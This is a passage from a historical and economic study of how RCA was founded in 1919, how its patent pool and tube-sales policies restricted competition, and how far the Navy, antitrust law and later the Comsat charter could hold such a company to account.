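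Britain turned out to have little need for the alternator anyway. In 1920 a British government committee recommended vacuum tubes for a planned chain of stations across the Empire, and rejected both arcs and alternators. British Marconi, which the Navy had pushed out, also did well with short waves. One of its engineers had covered long distances on 100 metres in 1920, before the amateurs' tests. In 1924 the company's signals from Poldhu, in Cornwall, reached Montreal, Buenos Aires and Sydney on 32 metres, overshadowing RCA's own short-wave trials in Maine.

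RCA also adapted. Its house magazine, *Radio Age*, later contrasted the massive towers of the early 1920s with the fairly small wooden poles that held up its short-wave antennas. RCA still had its stations and operators, most of them from American Marconi, and its agreements with foreign companies, most of which Young had negotiated. The alternator, which the Navy had gone to General Electric to secure, served RCA well for a few years and was then replaced.

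### The Second World War

The government hardly needed a promise of wartime service from RCA. Merrill points out that the Radio Act of 1912 already let the president close or take over any station in wartime, on payment of just compensation. Foreign ownership had been no obstacle, since the Navy took over the German stations at Sayville and Tuckerton while the United States was still neutral.

An American company could add a larger network that was ready for use. RCA (1942) advertised direct service with 49 countries that February, compared with seven at the end of 1923. *Radio Age* reported that RCA's automatic equipment could handle 600 words a minute, compared with 30 to 40 in the First World War, and that the company carried 150 million words in 1944, most of them related to the war. That was nearly seven times its traffic in 1922.

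RCA also worked under military orders when it had to. The Army's Signal Corps ordered the high-power stations in Manila demolished so that the Japanese would not capture them intact. According to *Radio Age*, RCA restored the link nine days later from the island of Cebu but lost it again within weeks when the Japanese arrived. In February 1942 it opened a direct circuit to Tehran. Until then, all American radio messages to Tehran had gone through London, even though the Navy had set out more than twenty years earlier to free American traffic from British routes.

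The armed forces also ran their own networks. The Army's communications service used automatic relay machines during the Second World War, before RCA offered the same technique to its customers, according to RCA's 1947 advertisement *New wings for words around the world!* *NTX Story*, an account of the Navy's wartime message system, describes Navy radio operators struggling to handle a growing number of messages while commercial firms such as Western Union were overloaded.

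Most of this evidence is RCA's own publicity, and none of it shows how much of the traffic was the government's. RCA (1944) claimed in an anniversary booklet that it had achieved the American pre-eminence its founders had created it to achieve. The figures do show that a large network was working. But by then the network relied heavily on short waves, which were not part of the 1919 settlement, and another American-owned company could have built it.

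### Would a licensing law have done as well?

Congress could have kept foreigners out more directly by refusing station licences to any company under foreign control. Hooper came close to saying this would have been enough. According to Howeth's summary, he told Young on 3 June 1922 that RCA was "perfectly safe" because no foreign interest would get a permanent licence to communicate with the United States without government approval. Hooper was arguing about China, and he assumed the government had a power that the attorney general had not found in the Act of 1912. The secretary of the navy had written in December 1921 that a rule against licensing foreigners was essential. Congress passed one in the Radio Act of 1927, which denied licences to any company in which foreigners could vote more than one-fifth of the stock, the same limit as RCA's own.

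An earlier law against foreign control would have worked better than RCA's articles did, because it would have covered every company. Howeth writes that British Marconi's directors sold partly because they believed Congress might pass such a law. A law would also probably have weakened Isaacs's bargaining position on the share price.

The service might have been much the same if Nally had bought out the British and carried on alone, as he first wanted. American Marconi would have kept its stations and operators and could have bought alternators without upsetting the Navy. Money would have been tighter, because General Electric took RCA shares instead of cash for the first twelve alternators, priced at $1,524,000. But American Marconi had been ready to order more than twelve in March 1919, so it could have afforded them.

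A law on ownership would have done less for the American position abroad. Young's example was Japan, where the government controlled its end of the circuit. He told the secretary of the navy in 1921 that if several American companies competed for Japanese traffic, any station that lost it would be almost worthless, and its owner would have to take whatever terms Japan offered. This problem was real, but it could have been solved without RCA. American Marconi would probably have been the only American company on the ocean routes for some years anyway, and Congress could have let officials reject a one-sided traffic agreement when they issued a licence.

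The settlement's clearest advantage over a law was speed. RCA was open for business less than eight months after Hooper proposed it, and three months before the Navy had to return the stations. Congress took until 1927 to pass a law, but the Navy caused some of that delay. Merrill reports that in July 1919, with his bill already shelved, Daniels wrote to the leaders of both houses to ask again for a naval monopoly. If the Navy had asked only for the foreign-shareholding limit in the 1917 bill, Congress might have returned to it sooner.

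## What did the settlement cost in competition?

RCA's monopoly of American ocean radio probably did the public little harm, because undersea telegraph cables still competed with it. The settlement did more harm in the domestic market for vacuum tubes and the radio sets that used them. The Navy had hardly thought about that market in 1919. By the summer of 1921, RCA and its partners controlled nearly every American patent a company needed to enter it.

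### The tube deadlock

After the war no company could legally make the three-electrode vacuum tube for the public. John Ambrose Fleming, a British engineer, had patented a simpler tube with two electrodes, and RCA acquired the American rights along with American Marconi's business. Lee de Forest, an American inventor, had added the third electrode and sold his patents to AT&T. Making the tube would therefore have infringed Fleming's patent if AT&T did it and de Forest's if General Electric did. Manufacturers had been able to make it during the war because the government took on the liability for infringement.

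In January 1920 Captain A. J. Hepburn, acting head of the Navy's Bureau of Engineering, wrote to the companies asking for "some agreement between the several holders of pertinent patents" that would let tubes reach the market freely. He wrote that some merchant ships had continuous-wave transmitters but could not get the tubes they needed to receive one another's signals, which put lives at risk. Hooper, who had drafted the letter, later told Congress that the Navy had also wanted to buy radio equipment without taking responsibility for the patents.

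Aitken thinks the companies would almost certainly have acted without the Navy's letter. In May 1918 a Western Electric executive had proposed that his company and General Electric form a joint radio company and split the rest of the electrical field between them. Albert Davis of General Electric was already sketching terms for AT&T on 5 January 1920, before the Navy's letter could have had much effect. But the Navy's request suited both companies.

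### How the pool grew

The agreement that General Electric and AT&T signed on 1 July 1920 went further than licensing each other's tube patents. It also divided the uses of radio between them. AT&T got exclusive rights in telephony by wire and in most paid radio telephony over land, while General Electric, and RCA through it, got radio telegraphy. The contract covered broadcasting only briefly and ambiguously. Young and AT&T's president took care to inform the attorney general, who said only that the agreement looked like "a good business arrangement".

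AT&T later said it would have preferred non-exclusive licences, but that General Electric and RCA had insisted on exclusive ones. Young also made each new partner buy shares in RCA. Aitken sees no technical need for this, since the companies could have exchanged patents without owning part of one another's business.

| Partner | Date of agreement | Main patents it brought | What it received |
|---|---|---|---|
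| General Electric | November 1919 | The alternator and improvements to tubes | RCA's orders for equipment and the largest block of RCA shares |
| AT&T | July 1920 | De Forest's three-electrode tube | Exclusive rights in telephony; 1 million RCA shares for $2.5 million |
| United Fruit | March 1921 | A crystal detector | 400,000 RCA shares for $1 million; a seat on the board |
| Westinghouse | June 1921 | The heterodyne, feedback and superheterodyne receivers | 2 million RCA shares; 40 percent of RCA's orders for patented equipment |

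United Fruit, which grew and shipped bananas, ran radio stations around the Caribbean. Westinghouse mattered far more, because it was General Electric's chief rival in electrical manufacturing. Hooper had encouraged it to enter radio so that the Navy would not depend on General Electric for equipment, and in August 1920 the Navy licensed its patents to a Westinghouse affiliate. That affiliate owned Reginald Fessenden's patent on the heterodyne receiver, which mixes the incoming wave with one it generates itself to turn continuous-wave Morse into an audible tone. Westinghouse then paid $335,000 for patents on two more receiving circuits, both by Edwin Armstrong.

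Westinghouse still could not get into the business. RCA had already signed up the main European companies for ocean traffic, so Westinghouse's negotiator came home without a traffic agreement. The company turned to broadcasting, opened station KDKA in Pittsburgh and had four receiver models ready by late 1920, but could not sell them without infringing its rivals' tube patents. RCA had a fine transmitter but no good receiver. The two sides came to terms on 30 June 1921, less than a year after the Navy had licensed its patents to build up a competitor to General Electric.

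RCA still had no factory. Except for the types AT&T had reserved, it agreed to order 60 percent of its patented equipment from General Electric and 40 percent from Westinghouse, which roughly matched their shares of the electrical business. The public could then buy that equipment only from RCA. According to the magazine Radio Broadcast, RCA controlled about 2,000 patents by the end of 1923.

### The economic case for a pool

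There is a good argument for pooling patents of this sort. Suppose four companies each own a patent that every radio needs, and radios cost nothing to make apart from the royalties. Competing manufacturers then charge buyers a price P equal to the sum of the four royalties. Buyers want Q = 1 − P radios, where 1 is the number they would take if radios were free.

An owner that charges a royalty of r earns r(1 − P). If the other three royalties add up to S, the owner earns most by charging r = (1 − S)/2. All four owners are in the same position, so S = 3r and each charges 0.20. The royalties add up to 0.80, and buyers take 0.20 radios. A pool with a single royalty earns P(1 − P), which is highest when P is 0.50 and buyers take 0.50 radios.

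| Arrangement | Total royalty | Sales | Owners' total income | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate royalties | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| One pooled royalty | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| No royalty | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

Buyers' gain is the difference between what the radios are worth to them and what they pay. Buyers and the companies both do better under the pool than with separate royalties, which is unusual for a price-fixing agreement.

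Separate owners charge too much because none of them bears the losses that its royalty causes the others. Suppose the four owners agreed, without a binding contract, to charge 0.125 each, a quarter of the pooled royalty. One owner could raise its royalty to 0.3125 and increase its income from 0.0625 to about 0.098. The other three would together lose about 0.07.

In the later 1920s, Radio Broadcast described radio set makers who ignored inventors' claims because it would have been "suicidal" to take a licence for every patent that might apply.

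The example somewhat overstates the benefit of RCA's pool, since not every partner's patents were essential. A set with tubes, for instance, did not need United Fruit's crystal detector. In general, n separate owners charge total royalties of n/(n + 1). With two owners, as in the original deadlock over the tube, royalties come to 0.67 and sales to 0.33, so a pool still helps, but less than in the example.

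The exchange of patents also had technical benefits. General Electric's large transmitting tubes used a method of joining glass to metal that a Western Electric engineer had perfected. In the autumn of 1922, such tubes replaced the alternators on two of RCA's ocean circuits for a sixteen-hour trial.

### Where the argument stops

This reasoning supports a pool that licenses everyone who will pay, but it does not justify keeping the patents for one seller. In the example, a sole seller that could make any number of radios would also charge 0.50 and sell 0.50, so excluding other sellers would not hurt buyers. But a real seller can be slow or short of factories. If it could deliver only 0.15 radios, buyers would be worse off than with four separate royalties, and they would also miss out on any better radio that an excluded company might have designed.

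The reasoning also applies only to patents that people need to use together. If two patents offer different ways of doing the same job, their owners compete for licensees, and in the example they would bid the royalty down to zero. Pooling the two patents would raise it to 0.50.

RCA's agreements did stop some of this competing work. Its engineers had been trying to design a tube that avoided de Forest's patents, but the company dropped the project in May 1920, as the deal with AT&T took shape. By August, Alexanderson and two RCA engineers had receivers meant to avoid Fessenden's heterodyne patent. These receivers were probably inferior to the heterodyne, but RCA had much less reason to improve them after Westinghouse joined. Critics in Radio Age (an independent 1920s magazine, not RCA's later house magazine of the same name) pointed to clauses that pooled "all future inventions". A partner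 that invented a better tube would have to share it with companies it might otherwise have beaten.

The exclusive rights also failed to prevent disputes among the partners. Once broadcasting became popular, they disagreed over who had the right to make transmitters, make receivers or sell airtime. AT&T sold its RCA shares and tried to keep General Electric's and Westinghouse's stations off its telephone lines, so those stations had to relay programmes over inferior telegraph lines.

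In November 1924 an arbitrator drafted a decision that favoured RCA's side on almost every point. AT&T responded with a legal opinion from John W. Davis, that year's Democratic presidential candidate, who argued that the contract, as the arbitrator read it, broke the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law. RCA and AT&T then made sure the arbitrator never issued his decision. Under new contracts in July 1926, AT&T left broadcasting, sold its New York station to RCA for $1 million and kept the business of connecting stations by wire. These contracts divided markets between the companies more clearly than before, even though Davis's opinion had been that the earlier division was unlawful.

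### Tubes for ships

The Navy had asked for the patent agreement so that ships could get tubes. For over two years after AT&T signed, only General Electric could legally make the three-electrode tube for public sale, and RCA was the only seller. Howeth reports that RCA refused to sell tubes to competing radio companies. It also refused to sell them to shipowners unless they bought or leased its equipment or paid for its maintenance service. Hooper, who protested to Young, believed that RCA's managers wanted a monopoly of ship installations to pay for a chain of coastal stations.

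RCA's directors relaxed the policy in April 1922, 21 months after the agreement with AT&T. RCA announced that it was "responding to the call of humanitarianism", but the new terms were still restrictive. Rival companies could only lease transmitters of up to 2 kilowatts for their shore stations, and had to pay RCA a share of the business they did with the leased equipment.

The Independent Wireless Telegraph Company rejected the terms. Fleming's patent expired that November, and de Forest, who had kept a right to sell tubes to amateurs, supplied the company instead. RCA sued in April 1923 and named de Forest as a fellow plaintiff. De Forest did not appear, and the trial court would not consider the case without him.

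Deadlocked patents do not excuse this conduct, because RCA already had the patents it needed to supply every ship. It was using them to win customers for a separate service in which it had competitors. Six competitors remained at the end of 1923, according to Time's *A Radio Monopoly?*. Some ship operators got tubes elsewhere, from Japan or from American makers whose legal right to sell them was doubtful. But after the Navy complained in April 1921, RCA hinted that it would sue commercial users who put tubes in equipment it had not supplied.

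### The broadcasting boom

Americans bought 100,000 radio receivers in 1922 and 550,000 in 1923. David Sarnoff, RCA's commercial manager, had predicted in 1920 that the company could sell a million sets in three years at $75 each. Demand turned out to be large enough for that, but RCA could not keep up. Aitken puts its receiver sales in 1922 at $11 million out of $60 million, or 18 percent. The larger figure probably includes parts and home-built sets, because otherwise the 100,000 receivers would have cost an average of $600 each.

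About 200 small manufacturers supplied most of the rest. Many sold sets complete except for the tubes, which the customer bought separately. RCA tried to stop this by urging its distributors not to sell tubes for other companies' sets, and it dropped distributors that ordered only tubes. It also sued manufacturers whose sets had sockets for tubes. They included seventeen companies with valid licences from Armstrong, granted before Westinghouse bought his patents. RCA argued that a set plainly designed for tubes infringed its tube patents even if the manufacturer had installed none.

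The small firms did better partly because they could respond faster. When customers wanted something new, RCA's salesmen had to tell engineers at two other companies, and RCA had to split its orders between those companies in a fixed ratio. Aitken found that smaller firms consistently introduced improvements sooner, even when they had to pay RCA royalties. That makes the settlement's damage to competition hard to measure. RCA could not have met the demand alone, and the public got its radios in large part because RCA failed to enforce the monopoly it claimed.

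RCA began licensing other reputable manufacturers in 1927. EBSCO's *Antitrust Prosecution Forces RCA to Restructure* explains that a company could get all the patents it needed through a single "package" licence. Time later counted 34 licensed makers of sets and 14 of tubes. This was close to the pooled royalty that the economic argument supports, but it came six years after RCA assembled the patents. Howeth thinks the delay cost RCA's stockholders and the public millions of dollars, most of which went to patent lawyers.

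The licences also required set makers to install RCA's tubes. De Forest's bankrupt company and several other tube makers challenged this requirement before Judge Hugh Morris in Delaware. Morris ruled that it broke the Clayton Act, an antitrust law of 1914, and the Supreme Court let his ruling stand, according to Time's *RPA v. RCA*.

### The government's case

The Federal Trade Commission (1924), which policed unfair competition, had described most of this in its *Report of the Federal Trade Commission on the Radio Industry*, requested by the House of Representatives and dated 1 December 1923. The commission found that RCA had a virtual monopoly of international radio communication and refused to sell or lease equipment to potential competitors in that business. It also found that RCA and its partners substantially controlled radio through their patents, and that other companies could hardly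 operate without licences from them. It warned that an RCA victory in its suit against Armstrong's licensees would "prevent all competition in the sale of complete sets". *Time* overstated the commission's finding when it reported a virtual monopoly of the whole radio industry.

The House had not asked the commission to decide whether RCA had broken the law. But in 1924 the commission filed a formal complaint charging RCA and its partners with trying to keep control of the industry after their patents ran out, as Time's *Radio Monopoly?* reported. It dropped the complaint in 1928.

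The Department of Justice sued on 13 May 1930, three weeks after RCA agreed to give General Electric and Westinghouse more of its shares in return for their radio factories. The department wanted to separate RCA from those two companies and end the exclusive terms in the patent agreements. It relied partly on a recent lower-court victory over patents for refining gasoline, a ruling the Supreme Court later reversed.

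The government might therefore have lost at trial, but RCA had a strong reason to avoid one. Under the Radio Act of 1927, a company that a federal court had found guilty of monopolising radio communication could not hold station licences. In 1931, after the ruling on tubes, the Federal Radio Commission renewed RCA's 1,403 licences by only three votes to two, and RCA could hardly count on the majority's argument working again. According to Time, the majority reasoned that stations and receivers could communicate without vacuum tubes, so a monopoly of tubes was not a monopoly of communication.

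The parties settled just before the trial. The consent decree of 21 November 1932, U.S. District Court, D. Delaware's *United States v. Radio Corporation of America et al* (1932), contained no finding of guilt. Its main terms were:

- General Electric and Westinghouse had to dispose of half their RCA common stock within three months and the rest within three years.
- Their officers and employees had to leave RCA's boards within ten days, though Young and Westinghouse's chairman could stay for five months.
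- The companies could no longer treat any licence in eight agreements, dating back to November 1919, as exclusive, or enforce terms that kept one another out of a line of business.
- They could not make new agreements to divide fields or territory in restraint of trade.
- RCA's contracts with foreign companies and governments stayed in force, but the government could bring them to trial if the companies had not changed them within two and a half years.

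The court dismissed AT&T from the case the same day. AT&T had already replaced its exclusive agreement with a non-exclusive one, but the president of its laboratories privately concluded that none of the companies needed to fear new competition where it already had a "commanding position".

RCA did well out of the decree. It kept the factories it had gained in 1930 and had two and a half years before its former parents, General Electric and Westinghouse, could compete with it. They also cancelled $8,938,000 of the $17,938,000 it owed them, according to Time's *Big Pool Punned*. Sarnoff, by then RCA's president, had long wanted to be free of the two companies, and Aitken judges that the Justice Department won him things he could never have won for himself. RCA also remained the sole licensing agent for the pool, but it would now license outsiders at the same rates as General Electric and Westinghouse.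 The government had therefore kept the pool and removed the exclusion.

### Patents or the Navy?

RCA argued in its defence that no company could have built a radio system alone, and that the Navy had asked for the patent agreement. Young told senators in 1929 that General Electric, AT&T, Westinghouse and United Fruit had all owned patents but "nobody had patents enough to make a system". This was true of the three-electrode tube but less true of Westinghouse, which owned no important radio patents at the start of 1920. Westinghouse bought patents that made it part of the deadlock that year, largely because the founding of RCA had alarmed it.

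The Navy's letter is also a weaker defence than RCA suggested. Hepburn asked for tubes to reach the market freely, and a plain exchange of licences would have achieved that. He did not ask for exclusive fields, shared ownership or a fixed division of manufacturing. General Electric and RCA wanted the exclusive fields, and Young wanted the shared ownership.

Much of the harm would probably have happened without the Navy. American Marconi would still have owned Fleming's patent until 1922, and AT&T would still have owned de Forest's. Howeth compares RCA's refusals to license with the tactics of the old Marconi company, where many of RCA's managers had worked. Shipowners might therefore have had the same trouble with tubes under the old ownership.

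The Navy made the concentration worse. It brought General Electric's and Marconi's patents under common control and supported the monopoly of ocean traffic that shut Westinghouse out. When Young asked Hooper whether RCA should absorb Westinghouse, Hooper told him to go ahead, provided the government could review the deal first and would still have real competition among its suppliers. Hooper wanted one American company abroad and several at home, but the same patents covered both markets. A company strong enough to control the overseas market could use the patents to control the domestic one, and nothing in RCA's articles required it to license them to anyone.

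## Could anyone hold RCA to account?

The naval officers who had helped create RCA disliked much of what it did with its patents, and told the company so. But an overseer can hold a company to account only if it knows what the company is doing, has a standard to judge it by, and can penalize it for falling short. The Navy had to rely on informal oversight, meaning influence through requests, contracts, personal ties or a seat at meetings rather than statutory powers.

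### The admiral at the board meetings

Bullard attended 29 of 32 board meetings, by Howeth's count. The count almost certainly ends in July 1921, because Aitken reports that the Navy posted Bullard to the Far East that month. In these years RCA also cleared most of its major decisions informally with the Navy.

The government did not clear the deal that brought in Westinghouse. Hooper had supported the deal on condition that the government could review it first. Young signed a preliminary agreement on 25 March 1921 and the final contracts followed on 30 June, while Bullard was still attending. Yet on 20 September Hooper wrote to Young that a press report of the deal must be wrong, since Young had repeatedly assured him that the government would be consulted. By November, Hooper wrote in an official memorandum that Young was an excellent man but "we must take his word for nothing". Young apologised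 and said he had been in Japan when the others signed and had meant to write. This is a weak excuse, because he had signed the preliminary agreement himself three months before the final contracts.

It is not clear what Bullard knew. The directors may have settled the matter outside the meetings, or Bullard may have heard about it and assumed that Hooper, who worked in a different part of the Navy Department, had heard too. Either way, Hooper, who had set the conditions, did not get the news through Bullard's seat.

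The seat gave the Navy even less of a standard for judging RCA. RCA had invited Bullard to present the government's views on radio. Its articles listed no public duties, so he could tell the directors that the Navy disliked a policy but not that they had broken an obligation. He also could not penalize RCA, since he had no vote or veto.

Bullard may not have wanted to criticize RCA. He was watching over a company he had helped to found, and he later wrote of his pride in having assisted "such strong control of radio activities". Howeth reports that he and Hooper both turned down posts at RCA and accepted no gratuities, so there is no sign that the company bought their goodwill.

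### Hooper's letters to Young

Hooper tried harder to restrain RCA. On 11 December 1920, five months after the patent agreement with AT&T, he wrote to Young, RCA's chairman, that several people at the company were determined to have a monopoly of radio apparatus. Young replied in January that Hooper was expecting too much too soon. He asked Hooper to be patient while the company developed an esprit de corps and learned to cooperate with government agencies, in effect asking for time to persuade his own managers.

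Hooper replied four days later that he wanted RCA to sell tubes without restrictions, and argued that extra sales and goodwill would make up for any ship business it lost. He also wanted two strong companies to compete for ship-to-shore service, with shipowners free to choose between them. He complained that RCA's staff had begun to dictate the details of the Navy's equipment, and that cooperation had been better before RCA existed. He warned that the company's policy "must inevitably lead to the Department's withdrawal from any agreements" that the government was then observing.

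This threat seems to have had little force. The Navy had never signed the draft contract, and RCA had refused to exchange patents with the Navy. The Navy could order from other manufacturers, but Westinghouse, the strongest of them, joined RCA that June. Howeth found no reply from Young to these complaints in Hooper's papers. RCA eased its terms for ships' tubes in April 1922, sixteen months after Hooper's first letter. His protests may have helped, but by then RCA was also dealing with the broadcasting boom and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry.

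Hooper could also have used publicity against RCA, but he did not. In June 1922 he published an article on the company's founding in the magazine Radio Broadcast, praising Young's "sense of patriotic duty, totally regardless of financial considerations". That month he told Young privately that the public would not be against RCA if it had taken his advice on tubes, Westinghouse and China. He wrote that his disillusion was enough to make "a sad old man out of a patriotic, enthusiastic lad". Young replied that progress might have come in other ways, "very likely more advantageously", but that he had to work with the judgement and the people he had.

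In October Hooper tried a different argument, suggesting that RCA's shareholders would gladly give up part of their dividends for something they could take patriotic pride in. "Most Americans," he wrote, "are charitable at heart provided they get a reasonable dividend," but according to Aitken, RCA's common stock paid no dividend in the 1920s.

### The concession in China

The Navy's second attempt to restrain RCA was stronger because this time it had a rival company to support. In January 1921 Federal Telegraph, the Californian maker of arc transmitters, agreed with the Chinese government to build one station for trans-Pacific traffic and four for traffic within China. The contract required Federal to own the patents on its equipment, but the Navy had bought them in 1918. The Navy gave them back at the State Department's request, keeping a licence for the government.

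Young objected to a second American company in ocean radio. British, Japanese and Danish companies also claimed rights in China, and he proposed to pool all the radio concessions in a consortium like the one for South America. In December 1921 he put the case to Elihu Root, an American delegate to the Washington disarmament conference. Young argued that stations were too expensive, traffic too thin and wavelengths too scarce for companies to duplicate one another's service. He was willing to work with Federal, and to let an arbitrator chosen by Root settle the terms, provided RCA handled the American end. Major General George Squier, who was advising the delegation, passed copies of Young's letters to the Secretary of State.

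In one of the letters, Young told James Sheffield, a lawyer on RCA's board, to use the company in whatever way would most help the country, because what was good for America was also in RCA's interest. If the two interests were the same by definition, officials had no standard by which to fault RCA.

Navy Secretary Edwin Denby gave the plan general approval on 16 December, provided that the governments concerned agreed and that it did not create a monopoly of transpacific radio in the United States. When Hooper briefed Root five days later, he said, according to his own notes, that "monopoly is a very bad thing." He wanted Federal to have stations in the Far East and on the west coasts of both Americas, and RCA to cover the rest of the world.

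This was a change of policy. In 1919 Hooper had offered General Electric the Navy's help to gain a monopoly of long-distance radio, and he had later wanted Westinghouse inside RCA because ocean traffic could not support two companies. He may have been right to change his mind once RCA had absorbed its main rival, but Young could reasonably have been unsure which policy to follow.

On 22 December Young sent Denby a six-page reply. He said that competition between American ocean stations helped foreigners at America's expense, and that RCA should compete only with the cables. Denby refused. He shared Hooper's objection to an international pool, and wrote that even a pool within one country would restrict competition in equipment and ship service. If there was too little traffic for competition on every route, he preferred to give different oceans to different companies for the time being. He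 invited Young to propose another plan. Young instead asked the Secretary of State to put the consortium on the conference's agenda, and Root rejected the request in January.

RCA then got most of what it wanted another way, because Federal could not raise the money for its stations. The State Department's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922* include a memorandum by Walter Rogers, Wilson's former adviser on communications, who had discussed the problem with both companies. They were planning a joint company that they would control equally. Rogers favoured this provided Federal remained free to develop and sell its own transmitters, since its absorption would give RCA and its partners "a virtual monopoly" in making long-distance equipment. His support also depended on the companies making no deal with the cable companies to keep rates up.

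Rogers drafted eight points for the State Department to give the companies if they asked. Four stated what the department "hopes", and another said it declined to judge whether the companies' agreement was legal. Rogers noted that for a cable, the government could have covered most of these points in the landing licence, its permission to bring the cable ashore, but he had no equivalent for radio.

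In August 1922 Schwerin, Federal's president, told the State Department that his company and RCA would jointly own and control the new firm. But when they formed it on 8 September, RCA took 70 percent of the stock, and the American end of the circuit was to be an RCA station. RCA already ran the commercial circuit to Japan. Less than nine months after Denby set his conditions, it was therefore in line for the transpacific monopoly he had tried to prevent.

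His objection to an international pool did not last either. In June 1923 Schwerin complained that RCA seemed to have talked the State Department out of its opposition to a consortium, and predicted that RCA would drop Federal's interests to get a good deal. Schurman (1923), the American minister in China, cabled the complaint to Washington. Aitken records that the department did reluctantly approve a consortium with the British, French and Japanese, but Federal kept a place in it. Howeth's claim that the government would not consider a consortium was true only in 1922.

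China got no station. Japanese opposition and Chinese delays held up the work, and in 1927 RCA settled for relaying messages to Hong Kong through the Philippines. RCA was not to blame for this, but it had still gained control of the concession held by its rival, Federal, even though the Navy had returned the patents, backed Federal and put its refusal in writing. The Navy could have prevented RCA from gaining control only by finding Federal another source of money.

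### Which department spoke for the government?

In his letter of 22 December, Young also complained to Denby about Washington's handling of radio. "Several different departments of the Government are attempting to deal with it," he wrote, and a company that cooperated with one often antagonised another. He knew of no department with the authority to set a policy.

Denby's reply, which Hooper seems to have drafted, named the Navy as that department. It said that President Theodore Roosevelt had given the Navy the responsibility in 1904, and that the Navy and War departments were in full accord. Neither claim was strong. Roosevelt had acted on the report of an interdepartmental board trying to end squabbles over the government's own radio stations, well before there was a commercial ocean service to regulate. As for the War Department, Squier told Congress that the Army did not entirely agree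 with how the Navy had handled the founding of RCA, and that he saw no reason for General Electric to have a separate company to sell its radio equipment. The State and Commerce departments also overruled the Navy on the South American consortium.

Young was right, but the confusion also suited him, because with no department clearly in charge he could keep asking until someone agreed. He was a friend of Herbert Hoover, the commerce secretary, and Hooper noticed that RCA was increasingly taking its questions to Hoover's department. Young appealed to Root, Denby and the Secretary of State over China within a month.

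The lack of a clear authority was less convenient for RCA when it wanted an answer it could rely on. In April 1924 Rudolph Spreckels, who had just become Federal's largest shareholder, alleged that the contracts with China were deceptive because they described a partnership without disclosing that China would pay the entire cost. Harbord, RCA's president, wrote to the Secretary of State that the company believed the contracts were honest but would join in cancelling them if China said it had been misled. He asked for assurance that RCA could properly continue "from the standpoint of morality and business integrity". The letter reflects well on RCA and suggests that it wanted official guidance when its own reputation was at risk. But two years earlier Rogers had advised the State Department not to judge the legality of the venture.

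### What the missing charter cost

Aitken argues that when General Electric went ahead without a federal charter in 1919, it lost an explicit statement that the new company served a public purpose, which was more valuable than patents or wavelengths. In speeches, magazine articles and testimony to Congress, RCA still claimed to be the government's chosen instrument, but this claim was not a secure defence when critics attacked RCA as a monopoly.

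This is partly fair. General Electric had given up a large sale at the Navy's request, and the Justice Department later sued over a patent agreement that the Navy had asked for and an attorney general had looked at without objecting. But RCA had weakened its own case. The Federal Trade Commission pointed out that the Navy had seen and approved all the patent agreements except the one with Westinghouse. A charter would also have protected RCA only when it was doing what the charter authorised. The 1919 drafts were about ocean telegraphy, while much of the later trouble was about radio sets.

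The missing charter also hurt the government, which had no list of RCA's duties to point to. Under the draft contract, RCA would have needed the Navy's written consent for any radio agreement with a foreign company. Denby could have used that clause to block the China consortium. Without it, he could only express disapproval. The clause would not have stopped RCA from taking control of Federal's venture, since both companies were American.

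It is less certain that a charter would have settled the dispute over tubes. Howeth writes that its planners expected RCA to license reputable manufacturers freely, but that the draft contained nothing about making or selling equipment. That expectation would have helped Hooper little more than Young's assurances did.

### Thirteen years

Without a charter to enforce, the government had to fall back on general law, and that took a long time.

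| Date | Event | Time since RCA's incorporation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 1920 | Hooper's first letter of protest to Young | 1 year 2 months |
| 21 April 1922 | RCA relaxes its terms for ships' tubes | 2 years 6 months |
| 1 December 1923 | Federal Trade Commission reports on the industry | 4 years 1 month |
| 13 May 1930 | Justice Department sues | 10 years 7 months |
| 21 November 1932 | Consent decree separates RCA from its parents | 13 years 1 month |

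The longest gap, nearly six and a half years, came after the commission had published the agreements and described how they worked, so ignorance does not explain most of the delay. Congress had a chance to act sooner. Aitken mentions a bill, passed by the House in the early 1920s but not by the Senate, that would have denied station licences to any company that tried to monopolise radio communication by controlling the sale of apparatus. By the time of the decree, Fleming's tube patent had been expired for ten years and General Electric had not received an order for a large alternator for eight.

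A defender of the settlement could reply that informality let RCA open for business quickly and adapt later. The draft contract would have run until 1945, but its terms for long-wave telegraphy would have looked dated within about five years. RCA could instead move into short waves and broadcasting without asking Congress to amend anything. Congress and the courts also did eventually act. The House asked for the commission's inquiry, and the Radio Act of 1927 helped push RCA into settling the government's suit.

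These are fair points, but most of the quick results came when RCA and the officials wanted the same thing. When they disagreed, the Navy waited sixteen months for a partial concession on tubes and lost the argument over China. Antitrust law, which applied to RCA as it did to any other company, finally forced a change. It let the government challenge RCA for restraining trade, but gave courts no reason to consider whether the company had done the job the Navy wanted it to do.

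## Would a formal charter have worked better?

In 1962 Congress created a private communications company and, unlike with RCA, wrote the company's duties into law. The Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, was to build the American part of a worldwide satellite network. Its record suggests that a charter would have let the government stop RCA from withholding tubes. A charter would also have left RCA dependent on a regulator, and that dependence caused Comsat a good deal of trouble.

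Congress could have let AT&T build the satellite system alone. AT&T had already launched an experimental satellite, but *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites* (Levin, 1965) reports that fear of a monopoly was so strong that nobody formally proposed this. Government ownership had a better case, since only the government could launch satellites and it had paid for much of the research. Its opponents feared that the government would then take over other parts of the communications business.

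### What the charter contained

Comsat was a compromise. The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* set it up as a for-profit company and stated that it was not a government agency. The telephone and telegraph companies, which the Act called carriers, could own up to half of it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had replaced the Federal Radio Commission, would regulate it.

| Subject | RCA's articles | Comsat's charter |
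|---|---|---|
| Directors | Government took part only as far as the directors allowed | 15 directors: carriers elected six, other shareholders six, and the President named three with the Senate's consent |
| Large shareholders | No limit | Carriers could hold 50 percent between them, and anyone else 10 percent; no carrier could vote for more than three directors |
| Foreign shareholders | 20 percent of the votes | 20 percent of the shares that carriers did not hold |
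| Foreign agreements | No duty to consult | Comsat had to tell the State Department about negotiations, and the President supervised its foreign relations |
| Customers and suppliers | No duties | The FCC had to ensure fair access for all authorised carriers, reasonable charges and competition among suppliers |
| Finance | No outside approval | The FCC had to approve borrowing and any shares after the first issue |

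While the carriers held half the stock, the foreign limit came to 10 percent of the whole company, half of what RCA had allowed.

The Act also gave Comsat public purposes. The company was to help set up a global system as quickly as practicable, serve poorer countries as well as rich ones, and strengthen competition in communications. Customers were to share in any savings. If Comsat acted against these purposes, the attorney general could ask a federal court to stop it, without having to prove it had broken antitrust law.

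### Intelsat

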